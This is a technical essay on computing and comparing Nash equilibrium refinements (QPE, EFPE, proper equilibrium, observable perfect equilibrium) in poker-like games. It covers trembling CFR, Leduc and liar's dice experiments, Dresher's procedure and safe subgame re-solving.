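The river endgame is the last betting round of a no-limit hold'em hand from the match in which Libratus beat top professionals. Farina and Sandholm allowed fewer bet sizes than Libratus had used, to keep the problem manageable. The endgame has about as many sequences as liar's dice but almost 150 times as many leaves, because so many pairs of private hands are possible. Farina and Sandholm also rewrote the payoff matrix to cut its non-zero entries from 21 million to about 167,000.

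The failures match the table of where ε appears. For EFPE, the high-precision solver stopped because it could no longer invert its system of equations at the available precision. For two-sided QPE, the commercial solver Gurobi failed on the first player's strategy but not on the second's. One-sided QPE worked for both.

The paper reports that one-sided QPE is roughly four to five times as fast as QPE. That is fair for the first player, but for the second player the ratio was often nearer two, and only 1.2 in the river endgame. The stronger argument for one-sided QPE is that it finished in some cases where QPE did not.

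Farina and Sandholm describe the river endgame as the limit of what refinement methods could handle at the time. They found that refined strategies took 10 to 100 times as long to compute as unrefined ones. Even for Nash equilibrium, Kroer and colleagues put the limit of linear programming at roughly 10⁸ positions in the game tree. Heads-up limit hold'em has more than a million times that many decision points.

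### Polynomial time, in theory

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the input. By that standard, nearly every well-known refinement is tractable in two-player zero-sum games. The latest addition is extensive-form proper equilibrium, in Ganzfried's *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (November 2026), which also lists the earlier results.

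| Refinement | What sets it apart | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form perfect | Trembles between complete plans | 2006 |
| Sequential | Consistent beliefs | 2006 |
| Normal-form proper | Worse complete plans are much rarer | 2008 |
| QPE | Ignores the player's own future mistakes | 2010 |
| EFPE | Trembles at every action | 2017 |
| One-sided QPE | Only the opponent trembles | 2021 |
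| Quasi-proper | Worse actions are much rarer, and the player's own later play is optimal | 2021 |
| Observable perfect | Trembles only in actions that both players can see | 2022 |
| Extensive-form proper | Worse actions are much rarer, and the player's own later trembles count | 2026 |

The entries for quasi-proper and observable perfect equilibrium come from *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) and *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022). Like one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, observable perfect equilibrium can be computed with a trembling linear program.

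The "proper" definitions are based on Roger Myerson's 1978 proposal that serious mistakes should be much less likely than minor ones. If one action has a lower payoff than another, a player may choose it at most ε times as often. With three actions, a player could choose them, from best to worst, in the proportions 1 : ε : ε². EFPE and QPE have no such rule, so they allow an opponent to make a disastrous mistake as often as a trivial one.

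This ranking is awkward to write as a linear program because the order of the actions depends on the solution. Ganzfried's algorithm allows every ordering of the weights 1, ε, ε² and so on, and every mixture of these orderings. The best mixture automatically gives the best action the largest weight. An information set with m actions has m! orderings, but the algorithm describes them all with only m² extra unknowns. It then solves the program exactly at one safe value of ε and computes the limit of each action's probability. In the acknowledgements, Ganzfried credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

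The safe ε is again the practical obstacle. Ganzfried's formula puts it below 10⁻¹⁸⁸ for a system of only 100 equations. Ganzfried does not claim that the method is efficient in practice and leaves a usable implementation to future work.

Outside zero-sum games, even a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) show that a normal-form proper equilibrium is no harder to compute in extensive-form games (those described by a game tree), which settles a question that had been open for almost two decades. But finding a proper equilibrium becomes NP-hard when the players' options are described by general linear constraints rather than a game tree. According to the paper, this is the first natural class of games where a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

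*Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) follows a smooth path of solutions for games with any number of players. The method adds a logarithmic or entropy term to the payoffs, which keeps every sequence in use, and gradually reduces the term to zero. The path ends at a normal-form proper equilibrium.

In zero-sum games, the algorithms in the table run in time polynomial in the size of the complete game tree, but this bound is of little practical use when the tree is too big to write down.

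### Regret matching with a minimum probability

Self-play methods such as CFR scale much better than linear programming, so it is natural to add trembles to them. In a 2013 tutorial on CFR, Todd Neller and Marc Lanctot suggested making random moves with a small probability, but they didn't work out what kind of equilibrium would result. In 2017, Farina and colleagues found a way to add trembles with almost no extra computation.

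Suppose an information set has n actions and each must have a probability of at least ε. That uses up nε of the probability and leaves 1 − nε to distribute freely. The strategy is therefore

σ(a) = ε + (1 − nε) × s(a),

where s is an ordinary set of probabilities that add up to 1. Regret matching can choose s. Instead of choosing between actions, the player now chooses between intentions: an intention to play a results in a most of the time, but sometimes in another action. If r(a) is the ordinary regret for an action, the regret for intending it is

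(1 − nε) × r(a) + ε × Σ r(b), summing over all n actions b.

CFR has already computed every r(a), so the extra work is trivial. The method also works with other linear restrictions on a player's probabilities, but its convergence bound gets worse as the allowed region gains corners. Setting a minimum probability for each action keeps the number of corners at n, so the regret bound for the game with trembles is the same as in ordinary CFR.

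Trembles let CFR continue updating at every information set because they keep both of its weights above zero. Each opponent action on the path has probability at least ε, so the opponent's factor in the reach probability is positive and regrets continue to change. The player's own factor is also positive, so the average strategy continues to change.

In the entry game with simultaneous updates, ordinary CFR left the regret for D at −0.25 permanently. With trembles of 0.01, the regret starts at −0.245. The opponent still enters once in 100 games and then nearly always plays R, against which D is the better reply, so the regret for D rises by about 0.0094 per iteration. It passes zero after 28 iterations, and the solver's side starts to play D more often. With CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero, this happens in iteration 3. The game with these trembles has only one equilibrium, at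 p = 1/4, so the average strategy approaches that equilibrium.

The opponent's average choice between L and R also recovers, but slowly. The opponent entered half the time in the first iteration and only 1% of the time afterwards, so the first iteration counts as much in the average as 50 later ones.

Learning is much slower where the opponent has to make several mistakes in a row. In Leduc poker, the worst-case bound on regret per arrival falls to 0.1 chips once an information set has built up a total weight of about 203,000. With trembles of 0.01, and ignoring card probabilities, reaching that weight takes up to about 20 million iterations if the path includes one opponent mistake, and up to about 203 billion if it includes three. These are worst-case figures, but their ratio of about 10,000 gives an idea of how much extra mistakes slow learning. A larger ε speeds up learning in these places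 but increases the loss from forced mistakes everywhere else.

This method approximates an EFPE, although game theorists generally consider QPE the better definition. CFR treats each information set separately, which suits a minimum probability for each action. The bounds for QPE apply to whole sequences and so link information sets. Farina and colleagues note that such constraints still needed linear programming.

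### The Leduc experiments

Farina and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker with three and five card ranks. They ran CFR+ with trembles of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, and compared it with ordinary CFR+ and the excessive gap technique, another fast solver. They measured exploitability in the original game (the sum of both players' regrets) and the maximum conditional regret at any information set.

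In five-rank Leduc, both ordinary solvers ended with a maximum conditional regret about 100 times that of the best versions with trembles. In three-rank Leduc, the ordinary excessive gap technique did just as badly, and ordinary CFR+ did a little better, though its regret was still more than ten times as high.

With a tremble of 0.001, regret at rarely reached information sets fell slowly. With trembles of 0.05 and 0.1, it fell quickly but then plateaued at a fairly high level, because the forced mistakes themselves cause regret. Trembles between 0.005 and 0.01 gave the best results.

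All versions of CFR+ approached a Nash equilibrium at almost the same rate until the versions with trembles reached a floor in exploitability. With a fixed tremble, more computation can't remove this floor. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the king and faces a bet should always call, which wins 2 chips. With trembles of 0.01, the player has to fold 1% of the time and lose 1 chip instead. A larger tremble raises the floor, so anyone using the method has to accept a slightly lower guarantee in exchange for better play in rare situations.

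The experiments don't show how far this scales. Five-rank Leduc has only 780 information sets, and Farina and colleagues didn't combine trembles with sampling or abstraction, both of which the largest games require. Sampling seems more worrying, because a program that samples the opponent's actions would visit a situation that follows three mistakes about once in a million tries, and each visit would cause a very large update.

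### A smoothing method

In the same year, Kroer and colleagues added trembles to Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique, which treats the game as an optimisation problem. A player's guaranteed payoff is hard to optimise because it has sharp kinks where the opponent's best reply jumps from one action to another as the player's strategy changes. The technique rounds off the kinks by adding an entropy term to the opponent's problem, which makes the reply change gradually, and then reduces the rounding step by step. The error after T iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for CFR in theory.

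To add trembles, Kroer and colleagues rescale the probabilities. If each of n actions has a minimum probability of ε, then (σ(a) − ε)/(1 − nε) again ranges from 0 to 1. They apply the entropy term to this rescaled probability and prove that the 1/T rate still holds.

Their results on five-rank Leduc are very similar to those for CFR+ with trembles. The maximum conditional regret was about 100 times lower than for the ordinary solvers, trembles between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best, and exploitability fell at the usual rate before it reached a floor. Two rather different algorithms benefited from the same change by about the same amount, which suggests that the trembles caused the improvement. Both results come from the same small game, though, and the paper notes that a QPE version would probably need a different smoothing function.

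### What a fixed tremble does not guarantee

The main objection to both methods is that they find approximate solutions to an approximate definition, with no guarantee of finding or even approximating a true EFPE or QPE. Farina and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, and Farina and Sandholm repeated it in 2021. Farina and Sandholm had helped to invent both methods and co-wrote both 2017 papers.

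A small change to the entry game shows how trembles can go wrong. Let U win 200 instead of 4 when the opponent plays L. After In, the best strategy for the solver's side now plays U with probability 1/200 and guarantees 1.995. But with trembles of 0.01, the opponent must play L at least 1% of the time. Against an opponent who plays L exactly that often, U earns 2.99 on average and D only 1.99, so the solver's side plays U as often as it can. A real opponent who enters and always plays R then loses only 1.01, so the strategy gives up about half the gift, even though the tremble was in the range that worked best in Leduc.

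The maximum conditional regret does reveal this failure. The computed opponent loses about 198 each time the tremble makes it play L, so its conditional regret is 1.97. Fixed trembles are defensible in practice because a programmer can measure this regret and reject a strategy if it is high. The regret was low in Leduc, but a game with a few very large payoffs, such as no-limit poker with deep stacks, might need much smaller trembles, which would slow learning.

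### Shrinking the trembles during the run

A natural approach is to start with large trembles and reduce them over time. Kroer et al. and Farina et al. both suggested this in 2017 and saw the same difficulty. If the trembles shrink too fast, the strategy at rarely reached information sets stops changing before it becomes good, and if they shrink too slowly, exploitability stays high.

In August 2025, Ren, Sun and colleagues proposed using regret to determine when to reduce ε, in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*. Their algorithm checks the maximum regret at any information set, assuming that play has reached it. When this falls below a threshold, the algorithm multiplies both ε and the threshold by the same factor. In five-rank Leduc, for example, ε starts at 0.1, the threshold starts at 0.5 and the factor is one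 half. It takes seven cuts to bring ε below 0.001, and the last can't happen until the maximum regret is below 0.0078.

This regret is slightly more lenient than the conditional regret in the 2017 papers. It measures only what a player could gain by changing the action at one information set, with all later play unchanged, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The algorithm also removes the need for CFR's average strategy, which takes extra memory and computation. Ren and colleagues instead add

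μ × (reference probability − current probability)

to the value of each action, where μ is a small number. This pulls the current strategy gently towards a fixed reference strategy, so that it settles down instead of cycling. After a set number of iterations, the current strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. The final strategy, or "last iterate", is the one to use.

Ren and colleagues report that Meng and colleagues combined this pull with CFR+ in 2023 but couldn't prove that the combination converges in games with several moves. In 2024, Bernasconi and colleagues published a last-iterate method for EFPE that uses a different learning rule, optimistic mirror descent. Ren and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, their method's current strategy converges to an equilibrium of the game with trembles. The proof requires infinitely many iterations between changes of the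 reference strategy, but in practice they used between 1 and 200.

They tested the algorithm on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids. With ε fixed at 0.1, regret fell quickly but exploitability stayed high. With ε fixed at 0.001, regret fell slowly, and in the smaller version of Goofspiel it didn't fall at all. A fixed ε of 0.01 was the best compromise, in line with the 2017 results. The adaptive version did better than any fixed setting. It brought ε to 0.001 or lower in every game while reducing both exploitability and regret. The regret fluctuated, though, because every cut in ε changes the equilibrium the algorithm is approaching.

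The comparison with older methods is less convincing. Ren and colleagues ran CFR+ and the excessive gap technique only with fixed trembles of 0.001, which had already proved too slow in 2017. A fairer test would have included 0.005 and 0.01. They also tuned their own algorithm separately for each game by searching over several settings, and the chosen factor for shrinking ε ranged from 0.1 to 0.95. Someone with a new, large game would have to repeat this search, and each attempt would take much more computation.

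The most striking result came from the larger version of liar's dice, which has 24,576 information sets, where the maximum regret fell below 10⁻¹⁰. This result also helps to separate the two ideas, because the reference strategy changed after every iteration, so it always equalled the current strategy and the pull towards it was zero. The algorithm was therefore just CFR+ with shrinking trembles. Ren and colleagues explain that this game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's, and that CFR's current strategy converges in such games without any help. Poker games usually have no strict equilibrium, because bluffing requires players to mix between equally good actions.

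The games in these self-play experiments are all smaller than the river endgame that Farina and Sandholm solved exactly in 2021. Liar's dice has 147,420 leaves, compared with 21.6 million in the endgame. Self-play should in principle scale to much larger games than linear programming can, as it does for Nash equilibrium, but the published tests of CFR with trembles had not yet included such games.

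## Which mistakes should a strategy prepare for, and does preparing pay?

Trembles force a strategy to account for mistakes, but someone has to choose how likely each mistake is, and that choice can determine the resulting strategy. In the X/Y game, for example, the opponent should end the game at once, which gives both players 0, but it can mistakenly play X or Y instead. The solver's side sees that the opponent has made a mistake but not which one. It replies l or r and receives the following amount from the opponent.

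| Solver's side | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|
| l | 3 | 1 |
| r | 1 | 5 |

Both mistakes lose at least 1 whatever the reply, so every mixture of l and r has an exploitability of zero.

Suppose the opponent must make each of the mistakes X and Y with probability at least ε. It makes neither more often than it has to, so l adds 3ε + ε = 4ε to the solver's average payoff and r adds ε + 5ε = 6ε. The solver therefore plays r as often as the rules allow, and in the limit it always plays r. One-sided QPE, in which only the opponent trembles, also leads to r, because X and Y are both sequences of one action and so have the same minimum weight. If a real opponent then makes mistake X, the solver wins only 1, when it would have won 3 with l.

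The best action depends on the tremble probabilities the programmer chooses. If X has probability x and Y has probability y, l is better when 3x + y > x + 5y, which means x > 2y. If X is three times as likely as Y, l is optimal, and if X is exactly twice as likely, every mixture is optimal. The general definitions of EFPE and QPE allow any of these ratios, so they don't rule out either action or any mixture of the two.

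### Making costlier mistakes rarer

Under proper equilibrium, a worse choice can have at most ε times the probability of a better one, and ε shrinks to zero, as with trembles. *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) applied this rule to pure strategies, which are plans that pick one action at every information set.

In the X/Y game, let p be the probability of l. The solver's side earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p after X and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p after Y. Both amounts equal 7/3 when p = 2/3.

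If p were above 2/3, the opponent would lose more by playing X than Y. X would then be at most ε times as likely as Y, so the solver's side could be almost sure that Y had happened, and r would be the better reply. But then l could have at most ε times the probability of r, which contradicts p > 2/3. If p were below 2/3, Y would be the worse mistake, so the solver's side would expect X and should play l more often. Therefore p must be 2/3, and the solver's side wins 7/3 after either mistake.

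### Dresher's procedure

In *"Best" Strategies*, a RAND research memorandum written long before Myerson's definition, McKinsey (1950) looked for optimal strategies that also take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. McKinsey called an optimal strategy "best" if no other strategy dominates it, and proved that every finite game has one. The proof takes the opponent's pure strategies one at a time, each time keeping only the remaining optimal strategies that earn the most against that one. In the X/Y game, this selects l if the proof starts with X and r if it starts with Y. Both are best, and so is every mixture of them.

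Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, considered all the mistakes together in a 1961 book. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, describe the procedure, which for the solver's side runs as follows:

1. Find all the strategies that guarantee the value of the game.
2. List the opponent's mistakes, meaning the pure strategies against which at least one of those strategies earns more than the value.
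3. Suppose the opponent has to make one of these mistakes. Among the strategies from step 1, keep those with the highest guaranteed payoff.
4. Treat what is left as a new game and repeat from step 2, until all the remaining strategies earn the same.

In the X/Y game, step 1 keeps every mixture of l and r, and step 2 lists X and Y. Step 3 maximises the smaller of 1 + 2p and 5 − 4p, which gives p = 2/3 and a guarantee of 7/3. Only one strategy remains, so the procedure stops.

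Van Damme proved that running the procedure for each player produces a proper equilibrium. Proper equilibrium can therefore also be interpreted without a theory of how people err. The strategy guarantees as much as possible if the opponent makes any mistake, then as much as possible if the opponent makes a further mistake, and so on.

The procedure, as Dresher and van Damme described it, lists every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid the list by carrying the result of each round into the next as linear constraints. Their 2007 paper, *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, extended the method to games with hidden information, working with sequences of actions instead of complete plans. The method takes at most as many rounds as the opponent has actions. In practice, rounding errors build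 up from round to round, and Čermák and colleagues report that this can cause trouble in larger games.

The 2007 paper also shows that QPE can fail to secure the full benefit of an opponent's mistake. The opponent hides a penny heads or tails up, and the solver's side wins it by guessing correctly. Before the guess, the opponent can openly give the solver's side an extra penny, which is always a mistake. Without the gift, the solver's side guesses heads half the time. After the gift, QPE allows it to guess heads every time, because the gift reveals nothing about the hidden penny if the opponent is equally likely to make this mistake with either side up. But an opponent who has hidden tails then loses only 1, whereas a random guess would have won 1.5 on average. Proper equilibrium requires the random guess, because it assumes that mistakes that lose less are much more likely. If the solver's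 side always guessed heads, the opponent would lose less by giving the penny away with tails hidden, so tails would be the better guess after a gift.

The procedure's weakness is that it first considers the mistakes that lose the opponent the least, however little the solver's reply to them matters. Suppose the X/Y game had a third mistake, Z, which the solver's side couldn't tell from the other two, and after which l earned 0.2 chips and r earned 0.1. Z would lose the opponent the least against any reply, so step 3 would select l based on Z alone. Compared with r, l would earn 0.1 chips more after Z, but only 1 chip instead of 5 after Y.

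### Mistakes the opponent has yet to make

Myerson's ranking also covers future mistakes, with some odd results. In a game that Miltersen and Sørensen call "Up or Down?", the solver's side moves first and nothing is hidden. The opponent can hold that side to 0 after either move, but a mistake by the opponent gives the solver's side 1 after up and 2 after down.

If both mistakes are equally likely, the solver's side should always go down. In the proper equilibrium, it goes up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. The opponent then loses 2/3 on average, whether they make mistakes only after up or only after down.

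Miltersen and Sørensen defend this mixture by imagining that the opponent can train before the game. If the solver's side always went down, the opponent would concentrate on avoiding the mistake there. They compare the mixture to the way expert chess players vary their openings, although chess has no hidden information. In tic-tac-toe, the same reasoning leads to opening in the middle square with probability exactly 1/13. The argument is good against an opponent who has studied the program and prepared for it, but always going down seems better against a casual opponent.

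The extensive-form version of proper equilibrium in Ganzfried's 2026 paper doesn't require this mixture, because it ranks a player's actions only against others at the same information set. The mistakes after up and after down are at different information sets, so this version doesn't compare them, and any mixture of up and down satisfies it. X and Y are alternatives at a single decision, so both versions give 2/3 there. Ganzfried does not claim that the extensive-form version is better than other refinements.

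### Preparing only for what has been seen

Most refinements assume that the opponent could make any mistake in the game, including those that play has already shown it didn't make. In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, Ganzfried objects that this assumes too much irrationality, and argues that a player who has seen one mistake should assume the opponent is otherwise as rational as possible.

Suppose the opponent has private information t, such as a card, and takes an action a that no equilibrium opponent would take. The perturbed game requires only that

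Σ σ(t, a) ≥ ε, summing over the possible t,

where σ(t, a) is the probability of taking a with information t. Some version of the opponent has to make the observed mistake, but the opponent chooses which. An observable perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games as ε goes to zero. A program works it out after seeing the action and can do so again after each later one, and the resulting strategy is still part of a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

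In the X/Y game, the solver's side sees only that the opponent didn't end play, so X and Y together must have a probability of at least ε. The opponent would put all of that probability on whichever mistake loses less. The solver's side does best by making both mistakes lose the same amount, which again gives p = 2/3. The definition doesn't help with "Up or Down?", where the solver's side moves before anyone has made a mistake.

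Ganzfried's main example is a small no-limit poker game. Each player puts in $0.50 and has $2 left. The opponent receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and knows which. It can check, bet $1 or bet $2, and the solver's side can call a bet or fold. In equilibrium, the opponent always bets $2 with the winning hand. With the losing hand, it bets $2 two-thirds of the time and otherwise checks. The solver's side calls a $2 bet one-third of the time. The example concerns how the solver's side should respond to a $1 bet, which the opponent never makes in equilibrium.

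Let c be the probability of calling a $1 bet. With the winning hand, the opponent earns 7/6 on average by betting $2 and 1/2 + c by betting $1, so the smaller bet costs it 2/3 − c. With the losing hand, it earns −1/2 by either checking or betting $2 and 1/2 − 2c by betting $1, so the smaller bet costs it 2c − 1. When c is between 1/2 and 2/3, the opponent can't gain from the smaller bet with either hand, so every c in that range is part of an equilibrium.

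| Probability of calling $1 | Cost of the $1 bet with the winning hand | Cost of the $1 bet with the losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $1/6 | 0 |
| 5/9 | $1/9 | $1/9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | $1/3 |

EFPE, QPE and one-sided QPE all select a calling probability of 2/3. If trembles led the opponent to bet $1 equally often with either hand, calling would break even while folding would lose the $0.50 already in, so the solver's side calls as often as it can without giving the opponent a reason to bet $1 with the winning hand. Observable perfect equilibrium selects 5/9, where mistakenly betting $1 costs the opponent the same amount with either hand.

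Ganzfried's paper compares 5/9 with these three refinements but not with proper equilibrium. Dresher's older procedure also gives 5/9 here, since it too maximises the smaller of the two losses, but the new definition uses a much simpler constraint.

The paper recommends 5/9 to a player with no information about which mistake the opponent is making. This choice guarantees a gain from either mistake, but it doesn't fit the paper's description of the player as having a uniform prior over the two. If both mistakes are equally likely, their average cost to the opponent is (c − 1/3)/2, which is $1/9 at c = 5/9 and $1/6 at c = 2/3. A player with a uniform prior would therefore choose 2/3, as the older refinements do.

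The choice can matter more with deeper stacks. If each player has $100 left, then by the same analysis the solver's side can call a $1 bet with any probability from 1/2 to 100/101.

### What could justify an assumption about mistakes?

*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson's thought experiment doesn't explain why severe mistakes should be much rarer than harmless ones. The assumption looks plausible when a mistake is obviously terrible, such as folding the best possible hand, but much less so in the X/Y game, where how much a mistake loses depends on how the solver's side will reply. An opponent who has never seen the program's strategy can't know which mistake loses less.

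Equal trembles are no easier to defend, because they treat errors as random, whereas most errors have a cause that makes them recur. A program that groups two hands together in its abstraction will misplay them the same way every time. Ganzfried makes a similar point about people. Someone who bets $1 in the small poker game probably believes that $1 is the right amount, and didn't mean to bet $2. The sensible reply is to call with probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium strategy when $1 is the only possible bet, but none of the refinements produces this strategy.

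The next table gives the solver's average winnings after a mistake in the X/Y game, depending on how many of the opponent's mistakes are X.

| Share of mistakes that are X | Always l | Always r | l with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 7/3 |
| Half | 2 | 3 | 7/3 |
| Two thirds | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| All | 3 | 1 | 7/3 |

The proper strategy is never the worst of the three, but never better than both of the others. It gives up the chance of winning 5 to guarantee at least 7/3, which is a reasonable trade for a player who knows nothing about the opponent. A player with even a rough idea of the opponent's habits can do better, and Ganzfried says such a player should use that information instead of simply following an equilibrium.

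In the X/Y game, a player can use that information while still playing an equilibrium strategy, so a wrong guess about the opponent's habits can lose only part of the value the opponent gives up by making a mistake.

### How refined strategies did against imperfect opponents

Čermák and colleagues measured how much a player can gain from this choice among equilibria. For any fixed opponent, a linear program can find the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against it and the one that earns the least. These two payoffs bound what any refinement could earn, and they checked where the refined strategies' payoffs fell between them.

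They used three kinds of game. One was Leduc poker with the usual six cards. Another was a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players learn only who won each round, not what the other player bid. The third kind consisted of random game trees, with payoffs built up from good and bad moves along the way. The opponents also came from three sources:

- CFR, stopped before it had converged.
- Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games and favours the moves that did well. The version they used has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium when information is hidden.
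- Quantal response equilibrium, a model of human error in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's average payoff. At λ = 0 the player moves at random, and as λ grows, costly mistakes become rare.

The study compared a QPE, a proper equilibrium and an undominated equilibrium with the unrefined strategy from an ordinary linear program. For the undominated equilibrium, it used the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against an opponent who moves uniformly at random, which takes only one extra linear program to find.

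All three refinements typically came close to the best possible equilibrium strategy, did much better than the worst, and performed about equally well. In Leduc poker, the largest difference between them was 0.03 chips per game, against quantal response opponents who played almost at random. The largest difference was 0.008 chips against tree search and 0.00006 against CFR. Čermák and colleagues concluded that a dramatically better refinement probably doesn't exist, and that the undominated equilibrium is good enough for practical use.

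This conclusion is surprising given the small examples. In the entry game, where the solver's side chooses U or D after the opponent's mistake, the study's undominated equilibrium would always play U, because U does better against a random choice between L and R, and would therefore guarantee only 1 instead of 1.75. The researchers suggest that situations where the refinements differ are uncommon in real games. Their results support this for the games they tested, which had to be small enough to compute a QPE and a proper equilibrium. On somewhat larger versions of Leduc and Goofspiel, they could check only the undominated equilibrium, and the results were similar.

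The choice of equilibrium strategy sometimes made little or no difference. Against CFR opponents in Leduc, even the best and worst equilibrium strategies differed by less than about 0.01 chips per game. In random games where neither player could observe any of the other's moves, there was no difference, because a player who sees none of the opponent's moves can't reach an information set that arises only after an opponent's mistake.

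The refinements clearly fell short only against tree search in Goofspiel, where the gap between them and the best equilibrium strategy widened. Tree search had found the right actions but mixed them in the wrong proportions, a small example of a systematic error. Neither QPE nor proper equilibrium assumes mistakes of this kind, and the undominated equilibrium couldn't fully exploit them either.

### One-sided QPE against commercial solvers

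In 2021, Farina and Sandholm ran a similar test in larger games. They compared one-sided QPE with the unrefined equilibrium strategies returned by two commercial linear programming solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX. The opponents were the strategies that CFR produced over 10,000 iterations, from very weak at the start to nearly perfect at the end.

One-sided QPE usually earned more, but the size of the gain varied greatly between games. Farina and Sandholm report the gain as a percentage of the game's value. It was at most about 1% in four-card Goofspiel, could reach tens of percent in thirteen-rank Leduc and liar's dice, and was hundreds of percent for the first player in the river endgame. These percentages can make a gain look larger than it is, because the value of a nearly fair game is close to zero. In six-card Leduc, the value is less than a tenth of a chip, so even a 100% gain would be less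 than a tenth of a chip per game.

In liar's dice, however, Gurobi and CPLEX sometimes returned strategies that did better than one-sided QPE against the stronger opponents, those with an exploitability of up to about three times the game's value. An unrefined solver can find a good strategy by luck, and its strategy may also happen to suit a particular opponent's errors. In the river endgame, CPLEX seems to have had numerical problems, and its strategies did worse than one-sided QPE even against a nearly perfect opponent. Part of the gain over CPLEX there probably comes from CPLEX's inaccuracy and not from the refinement, so the comparison with Gurobi is more informative.

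The choice of opponents may also favour the refined strategies. CFR's average strategy includes its first iteration, in which it chooses uniformly at random. In the X/Y game, a CFR opponent makes both mistakes equally often in that iteration and never makes either again, so the mistakes left in its average strategy are split evenly between X and Y, as they would be under equal trembles. Against this opponent, r wins 3 per mistake and the proper strategy only 7/3. Against a person who always errs with X, r would win 1. CFR's errors are surely less regular in large games, but both studies used CFR to produce their opponents.

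Farina and Sandholm call their experiment a "first smoke test" and warn that it doesn't prove refinements have a significant advantage against people. They left experiments with human players, which are difficult to set up, for future work. They also left open whether one-sided QPE earns more in large games than an undominated equilibrium, which takes much less computation.

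## How does re-solving during play repair a strategy, and when is it safe?

A program can store a rough blueprint for the whole game and compute a new strategy during play for the situation it faces, so it doesn't have to prepare for every mistake in advance. In the entry game, the solver's side chooses U or D after the opponent makes the mistake of going In. Suppose the blueprint always plays U. After that mistake, the program can solve the small game that remains and switch to playing U with probability 1/4, which guarantees 1.75 instead of 1. It doesn't have to assume anything about how likely the mistake was, because the mistake has already happened.

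The end of a game is also much easier to solve than the whole. In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) re-solved the last betting round of no-limit hold'em during play. CFR with sampling visits any particular last-round situation only occasionally because there are so many, but a simplified model of one situation is small enough to solve exactly with a linear program. The poker program can also regroup the cards according to the hands the players are likely to hold after the betting so far. Re-solving significantly improved its results against the strongest entrants in the 2013 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

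Equilibrium refinements also become feasible to compute at this size. Ganzfried and Sandholm computed undominated equilibria and approximate quasi-perfect equilibria for these last-round situations, although no known method could do so for the full game. The undominated equilibria looked useful in early tests, but the results weren't statistically significant.

Re-solving is difficult because the opponent's cards are still hidden. The program has to solve what poker researchers call a subgame, which includes everything that can follow the publicly observed actions, for every hidden state that is still possible. The right strategy in a subgame can depend on parts of the game that play can no longer reach.

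### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the opponent sees it. The opponent can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it shows heads and costs $0.50 if it shows tails. Otherwise the opponent plays on, and the solver's side guesses how the coin landed. The opponent loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The solver's side may also forfeit, which pays the opponent $1 and is never sensible.

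The guessing subgame looks symmetrical, but the solver's side should guess Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75% of the time. Let h be the probability of guessing Heads and t the probability of guessing Tails. By playing on, the opponent earns

1 − 2h with heads, and 1 − 2t with tails.

At h = 1/4 and t = 3/4, these amounts are $0.50 and −$0.50, exactly what selling pays. The opponent therefore averages zero whatever it does. The solver's side can't improve on this, because the opponent can always sell and average zero. If the solver's side guessed Heads more often, the opponent would profit by playing on with tails, and if less often, by playing on with heads. (A later passage in the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. Guessing Heads 75% of the time would let the opponent average $0.50.)

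The sale prices lie outside the subgame, but they determine how often to guess Heads. If a coin showing tails sold for $0.50 and one showing heads sold for −$0.50, the solver's side should guess Heads 75% of the time, even though the subgame itself would be the same.

### Unsafe solving

Brown and Sandholm apply several methods to one deliberately poor blueprint for this game. In the blueprint, the opponent plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The solver guesses Heads half the time and Tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits otherwise. The opponent's best reply is to sell heads for $0.50 and play on with tails, which also earns $0.50. Since the value of the game is zero, the blueprint's exploitability is $0.50.

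The obvious way to re-solve is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far and apply Bayes' rule. The opponent holds heads and plays on with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and holds tails and plays on with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the opponent plays on, the coin is therefore heads with probability 60%, so the best response is to always guess Heads. This wins $0.20 on average if the opponent follows the blueprint. But an opponent who sells when the coin is heads and plays on when it is tails earns $0.50 and $1 respectively, an average of $0.75. Re-solving has made the strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, which is why researchers call this method unsafe.

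The method is also undefined in situations the blueprint's opponent never reaches, which is where the blueprint is most likely to be bad. In one exact equilibrium of Coin Toss, the opponent always sells, so Bayes' rule can't give a probability of heads if a real opponent plays on. A programmer could assume a probability of 1/2, but then every guess earns zero on average, so the solver may return any of them.

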